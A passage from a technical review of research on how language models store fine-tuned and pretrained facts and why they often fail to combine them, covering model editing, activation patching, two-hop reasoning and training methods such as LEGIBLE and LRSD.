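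In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others. Accuracy on the first fact was 8% to 9% if the later ten came as repeated statements and 44% to 48% if they came in varied examples. How the first fact had been taught made little difference.

O'Neill and colleagues found traces of forgotten facts. They looked at facts that the model had been taught through repeated statements but now failed every question about. The model's log-probability for the original statement was still higher than before training, and the median fact kept 69% of that initial gain. This doesn't prove that the whole fact survives, but it suggests that failing to answer is a poor measure of erasure.

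Pretrained facts show a similar gap between storage and recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they didn't reason first.

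Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded once in a helpful context, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. Still, rare facts were nearly as likely as popular ones to be encoded, but often more than 25 percentage points less likely to be recalled. Recall of facts from pretraining can therefore also depend on familiar wording.

### A theory of relation coverage

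Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, studied mathematically when fine-tuning on some questions lets a model answer others. In their setup, each pretraining sentence contains a subject, one of several equivalent phrases such as "was born in" or "hails from", and the answer. The MLP learns to produce the answer from the subject and the phrase together. Questions replace the phrase with a new format token that pretraining never linked to any answer.

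Fine-tuning repairs this by linking the format token to the phrases through which the model learned its facts. It doesn't have to revisit every fact, but it has to cover enough of the phrases. Suppose that there are R equivalent phrases, that each well-documented fact appeared with K of them, and that fine-tuning uses n questions about such facts. If n is large enough relative to R, the error rate on the remaining questions is at most

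R exp(−nK² / 2R²)

With R = 50, K = 5 and n = 2,000, the bound is 50e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.2%. With K = 1 it is 50e⁻⁰·⁴, or about 34, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting the 0.2% bound with K = 1 would take 25 times as many questions. Xu and Chen also prove that if nK/R is below a certain constant, errors can remain common however well the model memorized the facts.

In this account, fine-tuning on questions gives the model a general way to retrieve facts already in the MLP, without adding new ones. This mechanism resembles the direction Jang and colleagues found. The proof makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that token vectors are perpendicular and that the second MLP matrix is fixed. The trends still held in GPT-2 models trained on film directors, where accuracy on unseen facts rose with both K and n. In Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning on questions about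 the capitals of well-known places gave 26.4% accuracy, compared with 20.9% for obscure places. That fits the theory, but the two groups of places differ in many other ways.

### Behaviours written into fixed positions

If training ties an answer to the vectors present at the time, tokens that are identical in every training example should be especially easy to use. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found signs of this for behaviours but didn't study facts. They copied the KV cache, the attention keys and values saved for earlier tokens, from a fine-tuned model into its base model, and the other way round, to see whether the behaviour transferred too.

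Researchers used LoRA to train 12 behaviours into three models of up to 8 billion parameters. Conventions such as always answering in German mostly transferred with the cache, and dispositions such as agreeing with false claims did so to a substantial degree. Capabilities such as extracting records in a fixed format mostly didn't transfer, and needed the fine-tuned weights while the model wrote its answer.

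Copying the cache one token at a time showed that a few positions accounted for most of the effect. They were mainly in the system prompt and the chat template (the markers that separate turns), and included the last token before the answer. These tokens were the same in all the training examples. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning writes the behaviour into positions that stay the same across examples.

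Recalling a fact about Andoria can't work entirely this way. Vectors in the system prompt come before the question, so they can't depend on which country the question is about. They could still put the model into a state that makes retrieval easier, but nobody appears to have tested this.

The film experiments allow one direct comparison. Nief and colleagues grafted fine-tuned weights at every prompt token except the last, which is equivalent to copying the cache for those tokens. In three of their four models, recall of the film facts stayed near zero. On this test, recalling the facts resembled record extraction more than answering in German.

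Nief and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which limits the comparison. Loos and Eberle fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B at a high learning rate to answer in German. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache, it answered in German only 21% of the time, compared with at least 78% for LoRA across the range of learning rates they tested in full runs.

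## How new facts connect to existing knowledge

After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can often work out which language people speak in John Doe's city, although fine-tuning never mentioned Japanese. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how this happens. The answer takes two steps, from John Doe to Tokyo and from Tokyo to Japanese, and the new fact can supply either step. Feng and colleagues built a dataset for each case:

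| New fact supplies | Training sentence | Test prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | John Doe lives in Tokyo | The people in the city John Doe is from speak | Japanese |
| Second step | The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe | The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple is | John Doe |

Each dataset had 20 invented names. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, on the training sentences alone. For each test prompt, they ranked the possible answers by probability and counted how many came above the right one, so 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 9.5. The average was 0.00 when the new fact supplied the first step and 1.80 when it supplied the second. The test is lenient because a model can rank "Japanese" above the other languages in the dataset and still be more likely to continue with a word that isn't one of the possible answers.

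### Informative, upstream and downstream components

Feng and colleagues sort a model's components into three groups. Informative components store the new fact in their weight changes, and only they need to change in fine-tuning. Upstream components turn the prompt into a vector that the informative components respond to, and downstream components turn the informative components' output into an answer. In the Tokyo example, upstream components recognise John Doe, informative components supply Tokyo, and downstream components look up its language.

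To find each group, Feng and colleagues scored every attention head and MLP at every token position. Let R be the log-probability that the base model gives the right answer. For a component C, the scores are

informative score = R(C has its fine-tuned weights) − R

downstream score = R(C receives its input from the fine-tuned model) − R

upstream score = importance of C with fine-tuned later layers − importance of C with base later layers

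The importance of C is how far the log-probability drops when the researchers replace C's output with an average one. Suppose that replacing the output of an MLP on the token "Doe" lowers the log-probability by 0.1 in the base model, but by 1.5 once the later layers have their fine-tuned weights. The upstream score is the difference, 1.4. The MLP's output hardly mattered for this question until the later layers contained information about John Doe.

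Feng and colleagues estimated these scores from gradients, much as Ou and colleagues did for circuits:

R(v₁) − R(v₂) ≈ (∂R/∂v)(v₁ − v₂)

For the informative score, v is the component's weights and v₁ − v₂ is its weight change. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the scores are better for identifying likely locations than for exact measurement.

When the new fact supplied the first step, early and middle MLPs at the person's name had the highest informative scores, and late MLPs and attention heads at the last position had the highest downstream scores. When the new fact supplied the second step, early and middle MLPs at the landmark's name were upstream, and late MLPs at the last position were informative. Some late attention heads at that position also stored part of the new facts.

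These locations resemble the enrichment and recall pathways that Nief and colleagues found for film facts. Their grafts couldn't show which components at the subject held a new fact, but in OLMo, at least, early and middle MLPs seem to hold much of it.

### Early and late layers support different questions

Feng and colleagues checked the scores by swapping weights. They fine-tuned the whole model and then reset either the first 24 layers or the last 8, much as Zhang and colleagues had done for Andoria. In a separate test, they froze one of these groups and fine-tuned only the other. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better.

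| Layers with fine-tuned weights | First-step fact | Its implication | Second-step fact | Its implication |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Last 8, after resetting the others | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| First 24, after resetting the others | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| Last 8, trained alone | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| First 24, trained alone | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
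| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

Either group of layers can learn the facts perfectly when trained alone, but the choice of group affects which questions the model can answer using them. If only the last 8 layers store "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the model produces Tokyo too late for other layers to look up the language spoken there. The mayor question is harder when the fact is stored too early, because its prompt names the temple and the model has to infer Tokyo before it can recall the mayor. If an early layer stores the mayor's name, the vector has already passed that layer by the time it represents Tokyo.

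The usefulness of a late-layer fact therefore depends on the question. A fact stored in the last 8 layers doesn't help the model answer the question about John Doe's language, but it works well for the question about the temple. For a fact stored in the early layers, the reverse is true. Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed at almost any layer, which seemed to make location unimportant. Feng and colleagues respond that location affects what the model can infer, and they recommend editing facts throughout the model.

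Ordinary fine-tuning already does something like this, since it changed both groups of layers. Resetting the first 24 layers reduced recall more than resetting the other group, but those 24 make up three-quarters of the model, so the comparison doesn't show that an early layer holds more of a fact than a late one.

### How pretraining could create the connections

Fine-tuning rewards the model for completing "John Doe lives in" with "Tokyo". This objective doesn't reward storing the fact in a form that helps the model answer questions about the language spoken where he lives. Feng and colleagues suggest that, during pretraining, the model develops components that can use facts in the form in which training normally stores them.

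If a model's weights already store the city where someone lives, and the model is then trained on a sentence about the language spoken there, it could memorise the sentence separately or learn to derive the language from the city. Learning to derive it trains downstream components that can also process facts learned later.

If this is right, the model has to learn facts before their implications. To test this, Feng and colleagues paired 20 cities with random animals and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo is paired with the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on facts and implications about 80 names, then taught it only the facts about 20 new names and tested it on the implications.

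Models trained on the facts first, or on facts and implications mixed, did much better than models trained on the implications first, even though all of them had learned the training material. The implications-first models still improved a little on the new names, so another mechanism probably contributes.

A second test tried to transfer the learned rule between models. Let F be the original facts and G be facts that assign the same people to different cities. Feng and colleagues combined the weights as

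W(new) = W(G) + [W(F, then implications of F) − W(F)]

The part in brackets is the weight change from learning the implications after the facts. Adding it to the model trained on G improved the average rank for G's implications from 9.13 to 1.13, although neither model had trained on them. As a control, adding the weight change from training on F's implications without the facts gave an average rank of 8.38. The transferred weight change must have included something like a rule from cities to animals. It also included some memorised answers, since the rank for the original implications improved from 8.55 to 3.30.

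The evidence for this account is weaker outside OLMo. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same general effects, but the effects were weaker and depended more on training settings. Under some settings, the order of facts and implications in training made little difference. Even in OLMo, when the learning rate was raised from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, the model recalled the facts about equally well but did much worse on their implications. These experiments simulated pretraining by training a nearly finished model further, so they don't show how the components first formed.

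Connecting a new fact to old knowledge can also produce false conclusions. For example, a model can learn to associate Tokyo with a tiger in the same way it might learn to associate Tokyo with Japanese. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments on five models that the same process of association produces correct inferences from new facts when the concepts are causally related and hallucinations when they are not.

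### Readability before fine-tuning

The Tokyo example also depends on the model being able to use the old fact. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) calls a known fact active if new learning can build on it, and inert if the model can recall it but not build on it in a given task.

Mehri and Schütze created new relations by relabelling old ones. A pretrained model can already place Paris and Munich in Europe and Tokyo in Asia. The researchers replaced Europe with "crab" and Asia with "zebra", then trained the model to pair Paris with the crab and Tokyo with the zebra, without stating the rule that linked animals to continents. If the model then assigns the crab to Munich, which was not in this training data, it has used what it learned about continents in pretraining. The prompts presented the animals as emblems in a novel, so the new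 facts didn't contradict real ones.

Before fine-tuning, they measured how easily a linear probe could read the original answer from the vector at the subject's last token. The probe first reduced that vector, h, to 16 numbers:

zₖ = vₖ · (h − μ) / σₖ

Here μ is the average vector, vₖ is one of the 16 directions in which the vectors vary most, and σₖ is the amount of variation along it. A linear classifier then predicted the continent from these numbers. Mehri and Schütze measured its accuracy on subjects left out of the classifier's training and subtracted the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer. They also measured recall, which is how often the language model itself ranked the right continent above the others.

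They did this for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every fine-tuned model got all its training subjects right, but accuracy on new subjects varied by relation. The table shows how strongly this accuracy correlated with readability and recall across the relations in each model. Where a control is used, the figure is the correlation that remains after removing what the controlled properties can predict.

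| Predictor of accuracy on new subjects | Controlling for | Pearson r, range over models |
|---|---|---:|
| Readability | Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Readability | Recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Readability | All four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | Nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall | Readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls were recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects appeared in a large pretraining corpus. Controlling for subject frequency alone left correlations of 0.85 to 0.91, so frequency explained little. The choice of labels also made little difference in one model, where labels from 13 other categories, such as artifacts and places, gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93.

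The model's errors support the same conclusion. For example, labeling Munich "zebra" corresponds to mistaking it for an Asian city. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 wrong labels back in this way and compared the results with the highest-ranked answers from the probe and the original model. When several explanations matched an error, they divided the credit among those explanations.

| Possible source of the error | Share of errors | Share after shuffling the wrong answers |
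|---|---:|---:|
| Probe's top three answers | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| Original model's top three answers | 11.5% | 7.3% |

The probe therefore predicts some individual mistakes, though most errors don't match its top answers.

Part of the high correlation is unsurprising, because the probe and the fine-tuned model both have to sort subjects into the same groups and both learn from the same training subjects. If a simple classifier can find the groups in the model's vectors, it should be easy to attach new labels to them through fine-tuning. The study also didn't change readability directly to test whether generalization changed with it.

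Even so, the result shows that recall is a poor guide to whether a pretrained fact will support new learning. One possible reason is that some facts become available only at the last position, so the model could recall them even if the probe can't read them at the subject. The model could also label Munich correctly without first retrieving "Europe". Fine-tuning could link "crab" directly to whatever the vectors for European places have in common, which would be a different mechanism from the two steps in the John Doe example.

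### Why single-location edits fall short

Model editing makes it easier to see why a new fact fails to connect to existing knowledge, because the researcher knows which weights changed. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) used ROME to change facts in GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave the new answer to 61.5% of direct questions but answered only 12.5% of multi-step questions correctly.

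One likely cause is that a ROME edit is tied to its subject's key. If a researcher changes Portugal's head of state and then asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, the prompt doesn't contain "Portugal", so its tokens may not produce the key that activates the edit.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) supports this explanation. Its interventions on MLP outputs at the last position showed that the second step relied on layers 17 to 21, which are deeper than the MLPs that usually retrieve a fact about a named subject. An edit in the shallower layers can therefore change the answer to a direct question but have no effect when the question only implies the subject.

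*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It tests AlphaEdit, a later method that also writes facts into early MLPs at the subject, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on two-step questions was 30% to 58% when the edit changed only the first step, but 6% to 12% when it changed only the second. Feng and colleagues' early-layer facts had the same weakness.

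Zhao and colleagues looked for the additional components that models use to answer multi-step questions. They used a gradient method like Ou and colleagues' to trace circuits for 100 two-step questions in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. MLPs dominated in layers 0 to 10 and stood out again around layers 17 to 22, and both attention and MLPs were active in layers 29 to 35.

The circuit for a direct question, which linked the game developer Crytek to English, was compared with the circuit for a two-step question that started from Crytek's game *Crysis 2*. Many components appeared only in the two-step circuit, mostly in the middle and late layers. However, this is a single example, and some of the extra components may have been retrieving Crytek from *Crysis 2*, which the two-step question also requires, rather than connecting the two facts.

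Zhao and colleagues found better evidence of a division of labour in a test of 100 cases. They changed the subject of each question, restored one attention head at a time to its original output, and measured the effect on the intermediate and final answers. Of the 54 heads with a noticeable effect, 14 mainly restored the intermediate answer, 9 mainly restored the final one, and 31 helped with both, which is too much overlap for a clean split into two stages. The median layer was 23 for heads that favoured the intermediate answer and 31 for heads that favoured the final one (p = 0.016).

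Their editing method, MCircKE, adds LoRA matrices only to the parts of the model in the multi-step circuit. They compared it with other choices on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large:

| Parts trained | Direct questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Traced circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| All MLPs | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |

When only the MLPs were trained, the model answered direct questions nearly as well as when the whole model was trained, but it did clearly worse on multi-step questions. Changes to attention therefore seem to help the model use a new fact, even when MLPs can store it well enough for direct recall.

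The traced circuit's advantage is harder to interpret. Training the whole model also changes every part of the circuit, so the circuit's better result may come partly from leaving other weights alone. Zhao and colleagues also found each circuit by running a multi-step prompt built from the same chain of facts. Someone editing a model without knowing what questions people will later ask wouldn't have that prompt to guide them. The advantage was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where MCircKE got 46.2% of multi-step questions right and ROME got 39.0%.

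### Whether the next step can read the new fact

An edit to one MLP can be in the wrong place for the next reasoning step to use it, but fine-tuning every layer doesn't guarantee that a model will connect a new fact to what it already knows. Shi used LoRA in all layers to teach models changed facts, such as that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. The models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time, but when asked for the official language of Lipnitskaya's country, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Latvia" instead of "Latvian".

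On 213 questions in which the new fact supplied the first step, all three models scored 30%. They scored 51% to 54% when the same chains used their original facts, which is a fairer baseline than perfect accuracy. Much larger models have similar trouble when they can't write out their reasoning. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered only 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory, although they knew every fact involved.

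Shi tested whether the second step still worked after fine-tuning. In a question about Lipnitskaya's country, the vector at the end of the phrase describing the country should represent Latvia. Shi replaced that vector with the base model's vector for "Latvia" from the sentence "This is about Latvia". On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28% to about 55% with each of several fine-tuning methods. Using vectors for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

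The model could therefore still use what it knew about Latvia once it had a suitable vector, but fine-tuning often hadn't supplied one. At layer 24 of 28, the vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, compared with 23% before the edit. In the base model, inserting the right vector worked best in layers 2 to 10 and failed in late layers, where too little processing remained to use it.

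Shi then added a term to the training objective that rewards a usable vector:

L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the fine-tuned model's vector for a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and e is the base model's vector for "Latvia". Another term kept the vectors for other people close to their old values. With this method, called LEGIBLE, the three models answered 62% to 71% of the two-step questions, more than they had with their original facts. They answered only 22% to 23% when the target was instead the output vector that makes the model output "Latvia". A fine-tuned fact can evidently connect to existing knowledge as well as a pretrained one if training puts it in a form that later layers can use.

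Shi's description of ordinary fine-tuning as writing facts near the output seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' results, in which early and middle layers stored facts that worked well as the first step of an inference. But Shi measured vectors and didn't test which layers' weight changes held the fact. The tasks also differed. Lipnitskaya already had a nationality that could compete with the new one, while John Doe had no previous city. Ranking 20 answers is also easier than producing the right one. Together, the experiments suggest that fine-tuning can store a fact where existing components can read it, but doesn't do so reliably.

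Shi also tried teaching Qwen2.5-7B facts it already knew, so that old and new answers didn't conflict. Each test question combined one of these facts with a second fact that the model also knew but this training hadn't covered. Accuracy was 75% before training, 57% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 89% with LEGIBLE. Some of the drop reflects general damage, because ordinary fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on the same relation for other subjects from 89% to 77%. The gain with LEGIBLE shows that pretraining, like fine-tuning, can leave a fact in a form that the model can state but not always use.

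## Why two memorized facts often fail to combine

To answer "Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?", a model must combine two facts it learned in fine-tuning: Andoria's capital is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. Copperton is the bridge, the entity that links the facts but doesn't appear in the question. Models can often recall both facts but still get such a question wrong if they have to answer straight away.

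Balesni, Korbak and Evans named this failure the "two-hop curse" in 2024. The revised version of their paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), describes experiments in which Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models learned invented facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models saw many wordings of each fact, but never the two facts in the same document. They could say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the intermediate steps, but without those steps their accuracy was 0%.

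The original title said that models trained on the two facts fail to learn what follows from them. The revision makes a weaker claim, because models did better than chance when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt, or when one came from pretraining. When the facts share a document, models may not be combining them, since a model that sees "Russ" and "Showing" together can learn to link them directly.

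### Knowing a fact and using it

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tracked this failure during training. They took facts from a biomedical database and an academic database, and the base models could answer at most 6% of direct questions about those facts. The researchers fine-tuned models on these direct questions, then tested them on two kinds of question that combined the facts.

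A chaining question requires the model to combine two facts through an entity they share, called the bridge. In one example, the model learns that the protein IGFBP3 is present in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The model must then name the drug that targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo.

An intersection question asks what two subjects have in common. For example, a model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that it carries the drug propiolactone, along with distracting facts such as a side effect of acitretin. The model must then name the protein that carries both drugs. This is much easier because either fact alone gives the right answer.

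Dai and colleagues call the shortfall the Knowing–Using Gap and measure it in two ways:

accuracy gap = final accuracy on the memorized facts − final accuracy on the questions that combine them

time lag = epoch when the combined question becomes reliably correct − epoch when the model has memorized the facts

To measure the lag between memorizing facts and combining them, researchers trained a separate copy of the model on the facts behind each question. With LoRA, Qwen2.5-3B took 10.9 epochs on average to memorize the facts for a chaining question. Learning to answer the question reliably took 16.9 epochs in the runs where it succeeded. After 30 epochs, the model answered 32% of the chaining questions correctly with LoRA and 61% with full fine-tuning. The measured lag excludes runs that never succeeded, so it understates the problem.

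The accuracies from these runs may be too high. A model trained on two facts has learned only two new answers, and the test question closely resembles one of its training questions, so it could answer "mecasermin" without identifying IGFBP3. Shi's results make this more plausible, because models trained on one case at a time with ordinary fine-tuning reached 81% to 89% accuracy on two-step questions whose answer was an object they had just learned.

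Training on many facts together makes this kind of guessing harder. With at least 100 facts, chaining accuracy stayed between 8% and 18%, even though the models recalled at least 98% of the facts. The gap remained with larger models and with different numbers of facts, up to 10,000.

### Moving a vector to another layer

To find out whether the missing information was already somewhere in the model, Dai and colleagues used a form of activation patching that they call self-patching:

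1. They run the fine-tuned model on the chaining question and save the subject's vector after every layer. In the example, the subject is "embryo".
2. They run the same question again and, at a chosen target layer, replace the subject's vector with the one saved from a source layer.
3. They let the remaining layers finish and check the answer.
4. They repeat this for every pair of source and target layers, and for every checkpoint of the fine-tuning run.

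If the target is layer 18, patching from layer 27 sends the information at "embryo" through layers 19 to 27 a second time, while patching from layer 5 makes the vector skip the layers in between. The patched vector always comes from the same prompt and model.

The results for each checkpoint form a square map with one cell for each pair of source and target layers. On the diagonal, the two layers are the same, so the patch changes nothing. Before the model had memorized the facts, patching rarely helped. Afterward, patches between certain layers often produced the right answer even though the model still failed without them. Among runs that later succeeded, at least one patch produced the right answer at the time of memorization in 73% of LLaMA 3.1 8B runs and 63% of Qwen2.5-7B runs, while the unpatched models were right in only 12% and 5%.

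As training continued, more pairs of layers worked. In successful runs, these pairs eventually included the diagonal, where both layers are the same, so the model could answer without help. In failed runs, the set of working pairs stopped growing before it reached the diagonal.

These are the final results for models trained on 1,000 biomedical facts at once:

| Model | Facts recalled | Chaining | Chaining with the best patch |
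|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.998 | 0.078 | 0.440 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.997 | 0.114 | 0.542 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.504 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.994 | 0.102 | 0.316 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.993 | 0.126 | 0.404 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.986 | 0.182 | 0.458 |

The academic facts showed the same pattern at lower accuracy, with Qwen2.5-3B rising from 0.052 to 0.288. Intersection accuracy was already high before patching, and the best patch raised it to between 0.92 and 1.00 in every model.

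When Dai and colleagues patched vectors into the middle layers, the most useful source layers formed two clusters, one early and one late. Patching into late layers didn't help, probably because the model had already moved the necessary information from the subject to the last position.

Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning first stores a fact in early or very late layers, which is enough for direct recall, but that multi-step reasoning requires the fact in the middle layers. They call this mismatch knowledge–circuit misalignment.

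The patches support the idea that a usable vector can exist at the wrong layer, but they are weaker evidence about which weights store the fact. Moving an early vector into a middle layer removes whatever the skipped layers had added, so it may work by removing something that interferes with the answer rather than by delivering a stored fact. Moving a late vector back to an earlier layer lets the layers after it process the vector again. Dai and colleagues did not reset or graft weights, which would have tested storage more directly.

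### What the controls rule out

In the 0.542 figure for Qwen2.5-3B, a question counts as recovered if any pair of layers gives the right answer. The model has 36 layers, so there are 1,296 pairs to try, and the researcher needs to know the answer to tell which pair worked. The figure is therefore an upper bound for this kind of patch, and no one could reach it in ordinary use. A fairer estimate would choose one pair using half of the questions and test it on the other half.

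With 1,296 attempts per question, some right answers could come from luck. As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted the subject vector from an unrelated question, which gave an accuracy of 0.184. But they inserted it only at the layer it came from, so the control had just 36 attempts per question. Some of the difference between 0.184 and 0.542 could come from the extra attempts.

Patching other positions is a better check on this, if each position had the same number of attempts. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorized the facts but never learned to combine them, patching the subject recovered 64% of the answers. Patching the end marker recovered 40%, patching either relation 20%, and patching a random position 14%, so the location of the patch clearly matters. But each run covered only the facts for one question, which made guessing easier than with 1,000 facts.

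Another control took the subject's vector from the direct question that the model had trained on and put it into the chaining question. Across pairs of different layers, the results had a correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinary self-patching. The useful vector therefore seems to exist when the model answers the direct question, so the gains probably don't come from a quirk of the chaining prompt.

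The comparison with step-by-step prompting is less convincing. Asking Qwen2.5-3B to reason in two written steps raised its chaining accuracy from 0.114 to 0.288, still far below the best patch. However, the same prompt cut its intersection accuracy from 0.798 to 0.387. The scoring counted any output without the label "Answer:" as wrong, so some of these failures may have been formatting errors. The comparison also favours the patch because it was chosen by looking at the answer, while the prompt is one that anyone can use.

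### Why learning stalls

The training objective gives the model little reason to move a fact once it can recall it. If p is the probability of the correct answer token, the loss and its gradient with respect to that token's score s are

L = −log p

∂L/∂s = p − 1

When the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, the gradient has a size of 0.5. At a probability of 0.999, it is 0.001, or 500 times smaller. The question that combines the two facts isn't in the training data, so getting it wrong adds nothing to the loss. Dai and colleagues argue that the spread of usable vectors stops for this reason. Zhang, Li and Wu made a similar argument about the Andoria facts when they reset the upper layers to bring the training error back.

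Dai and colleagues calculated the loss only on the answers, whereas language models normally learn to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) warns that findings from answer-only training may not hold under the usual objective. Predicting the rest of the text too would give the model more error to learn from, but might not help it combine facts.

### Training a middle layer to match a later one

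If the useful vector appears too late, training could push it into an earlier layer. Dai and colleagues' method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = −log P(answer) + λ · (1/|T|) Σᵢ ‖mᵢ − rᵢ‖² / ‖rᵢ‖²

T is the set of subject tokens. For each token i, mᵢ is its vector halfway through the model and rᵢ is its vector three-quarters of the way through. The program treats rᵢ as fixed when calculating the penalty's gradient, so the penalty adjusts only the layers up to the middle one. The method trains only on direct questions and needs no patching afterwards.

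| Model | Chaining, ordinary fine-tuning | Chaining, LRSD (λ = 1) | Relative gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.085 | 0.166 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.096 | 0.187 | 95% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.089 | 0.106 | 19% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.132 | 0.157 | 19% |

These are averages over the last part of training and three random seeds, so the baselines differ slightly from the earlier ones. LRSD did better in all 12 matched pairs of runs, and the models still recalled about 98% of the facts. But even the best model got more than four out of five chaining questions wrong.

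It isn't clear that LRSD works by moving a stored fact. Because the residual stream is a sum, rᵢ − mᵢ is what the layers between the two points add, so the penalty is small whenever those layers add little. It fell to about 0.001 by the end of training, which could mean that the middle layer already contained the useful information or that the later layers had stopped contributing much at the subject.

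The pilot experiments on Qwen2.5-3B gave mixed results. Applying the penalty to the tokens just before the subject gave no gain, and matching two late layers gave little, so both position and depth matter. But pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised accuracy from 0.102 to 0.159. This fits the finding that early vectors can also help, but not the simpler idea that the fact is stuck in late layers.

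Shi tested LRSD on questions that joined one changed fact to a pretrained one. It scored 11% to 25% on three models, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also damaged other knowledge, most severely in Llama 3 8B. That model kept only 7% of its correct answers about unrelated facts, compared with 65% after ordinary fine-tuning. Shi trained on one edit at a time and used subjects the models already knew, so these results don't contradict the gains on new facts. They do suggest that LRSD can have serious side effects that don't show up when only recall of the new facts is measured.

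### The wrong layer or the wrong form

Balesni and colleagues suggest a different obstacle. When a model learns "Russ's spouse is Hay", training produces a vector that makes it output "Hay". When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", "Hay" is the input. To answer a two-step question, the model must use the output of the first fact as the input for the second, and a vector suited to one role may not suit the other. Writing out the steps avoids this, because the model outputs "Hay" and then reads it back as an ordinary token.

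To test whether the order of storage was the problem, researchers also forced the model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, but it still couldn't combine them. Training the model to internally represent the bridge, the entity that links the two facts, didn't help either, because what it learned on the training questions didn't carry over to new ones. These results are evidence against explaining the failure by storage location alone, though the interventions may have been too weak.

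Where a fact is stored and the form it is stored in may both affect whether a model can combine it with another. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact separately and some of them in two-step questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been the second step of a training question. Otherwise, its accuracy stayed near chance.

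Researchers found that when a model recalled a single fact, its lower layers retrieved the answer and its upper layers did little more than turn it into an output. On a two-step question, the upper layers had to look up the second fact, starting from a vector for the bridge, which is the answer to the first step. Training the model further on the same single facts, with vectors as inputs to the upper layers, considerably improved accuracy on two-step questions. Making the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four also worked, because the second step could then use the same stored facts as the first.

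Passing information through the same layers more than once, which is called looping, doesn't automatically solve the problem of form. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the first pass often produced a vector from which they could read the correct bridge almost perfectly, but which was still poorly aligned with the bridge's input vector. Their method feeds both kinds of vector into the next pass, and it reached near-perfect accuracy on artificial tasks.

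The high two-step accuracy after training on the indirect Andoria texts shows that two fine-tuned facts can combine in an ordinary transformer. The colour passages in those texts already require something close to a two-step answer, which may be why the texts worked so well. The dataset has only 20 capitals, though, and the effect might be weaker for thousands of facts.

### Two-step recall of pretrained facts

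Models also have trouble combining pretrained facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", since those might not need the bridge.

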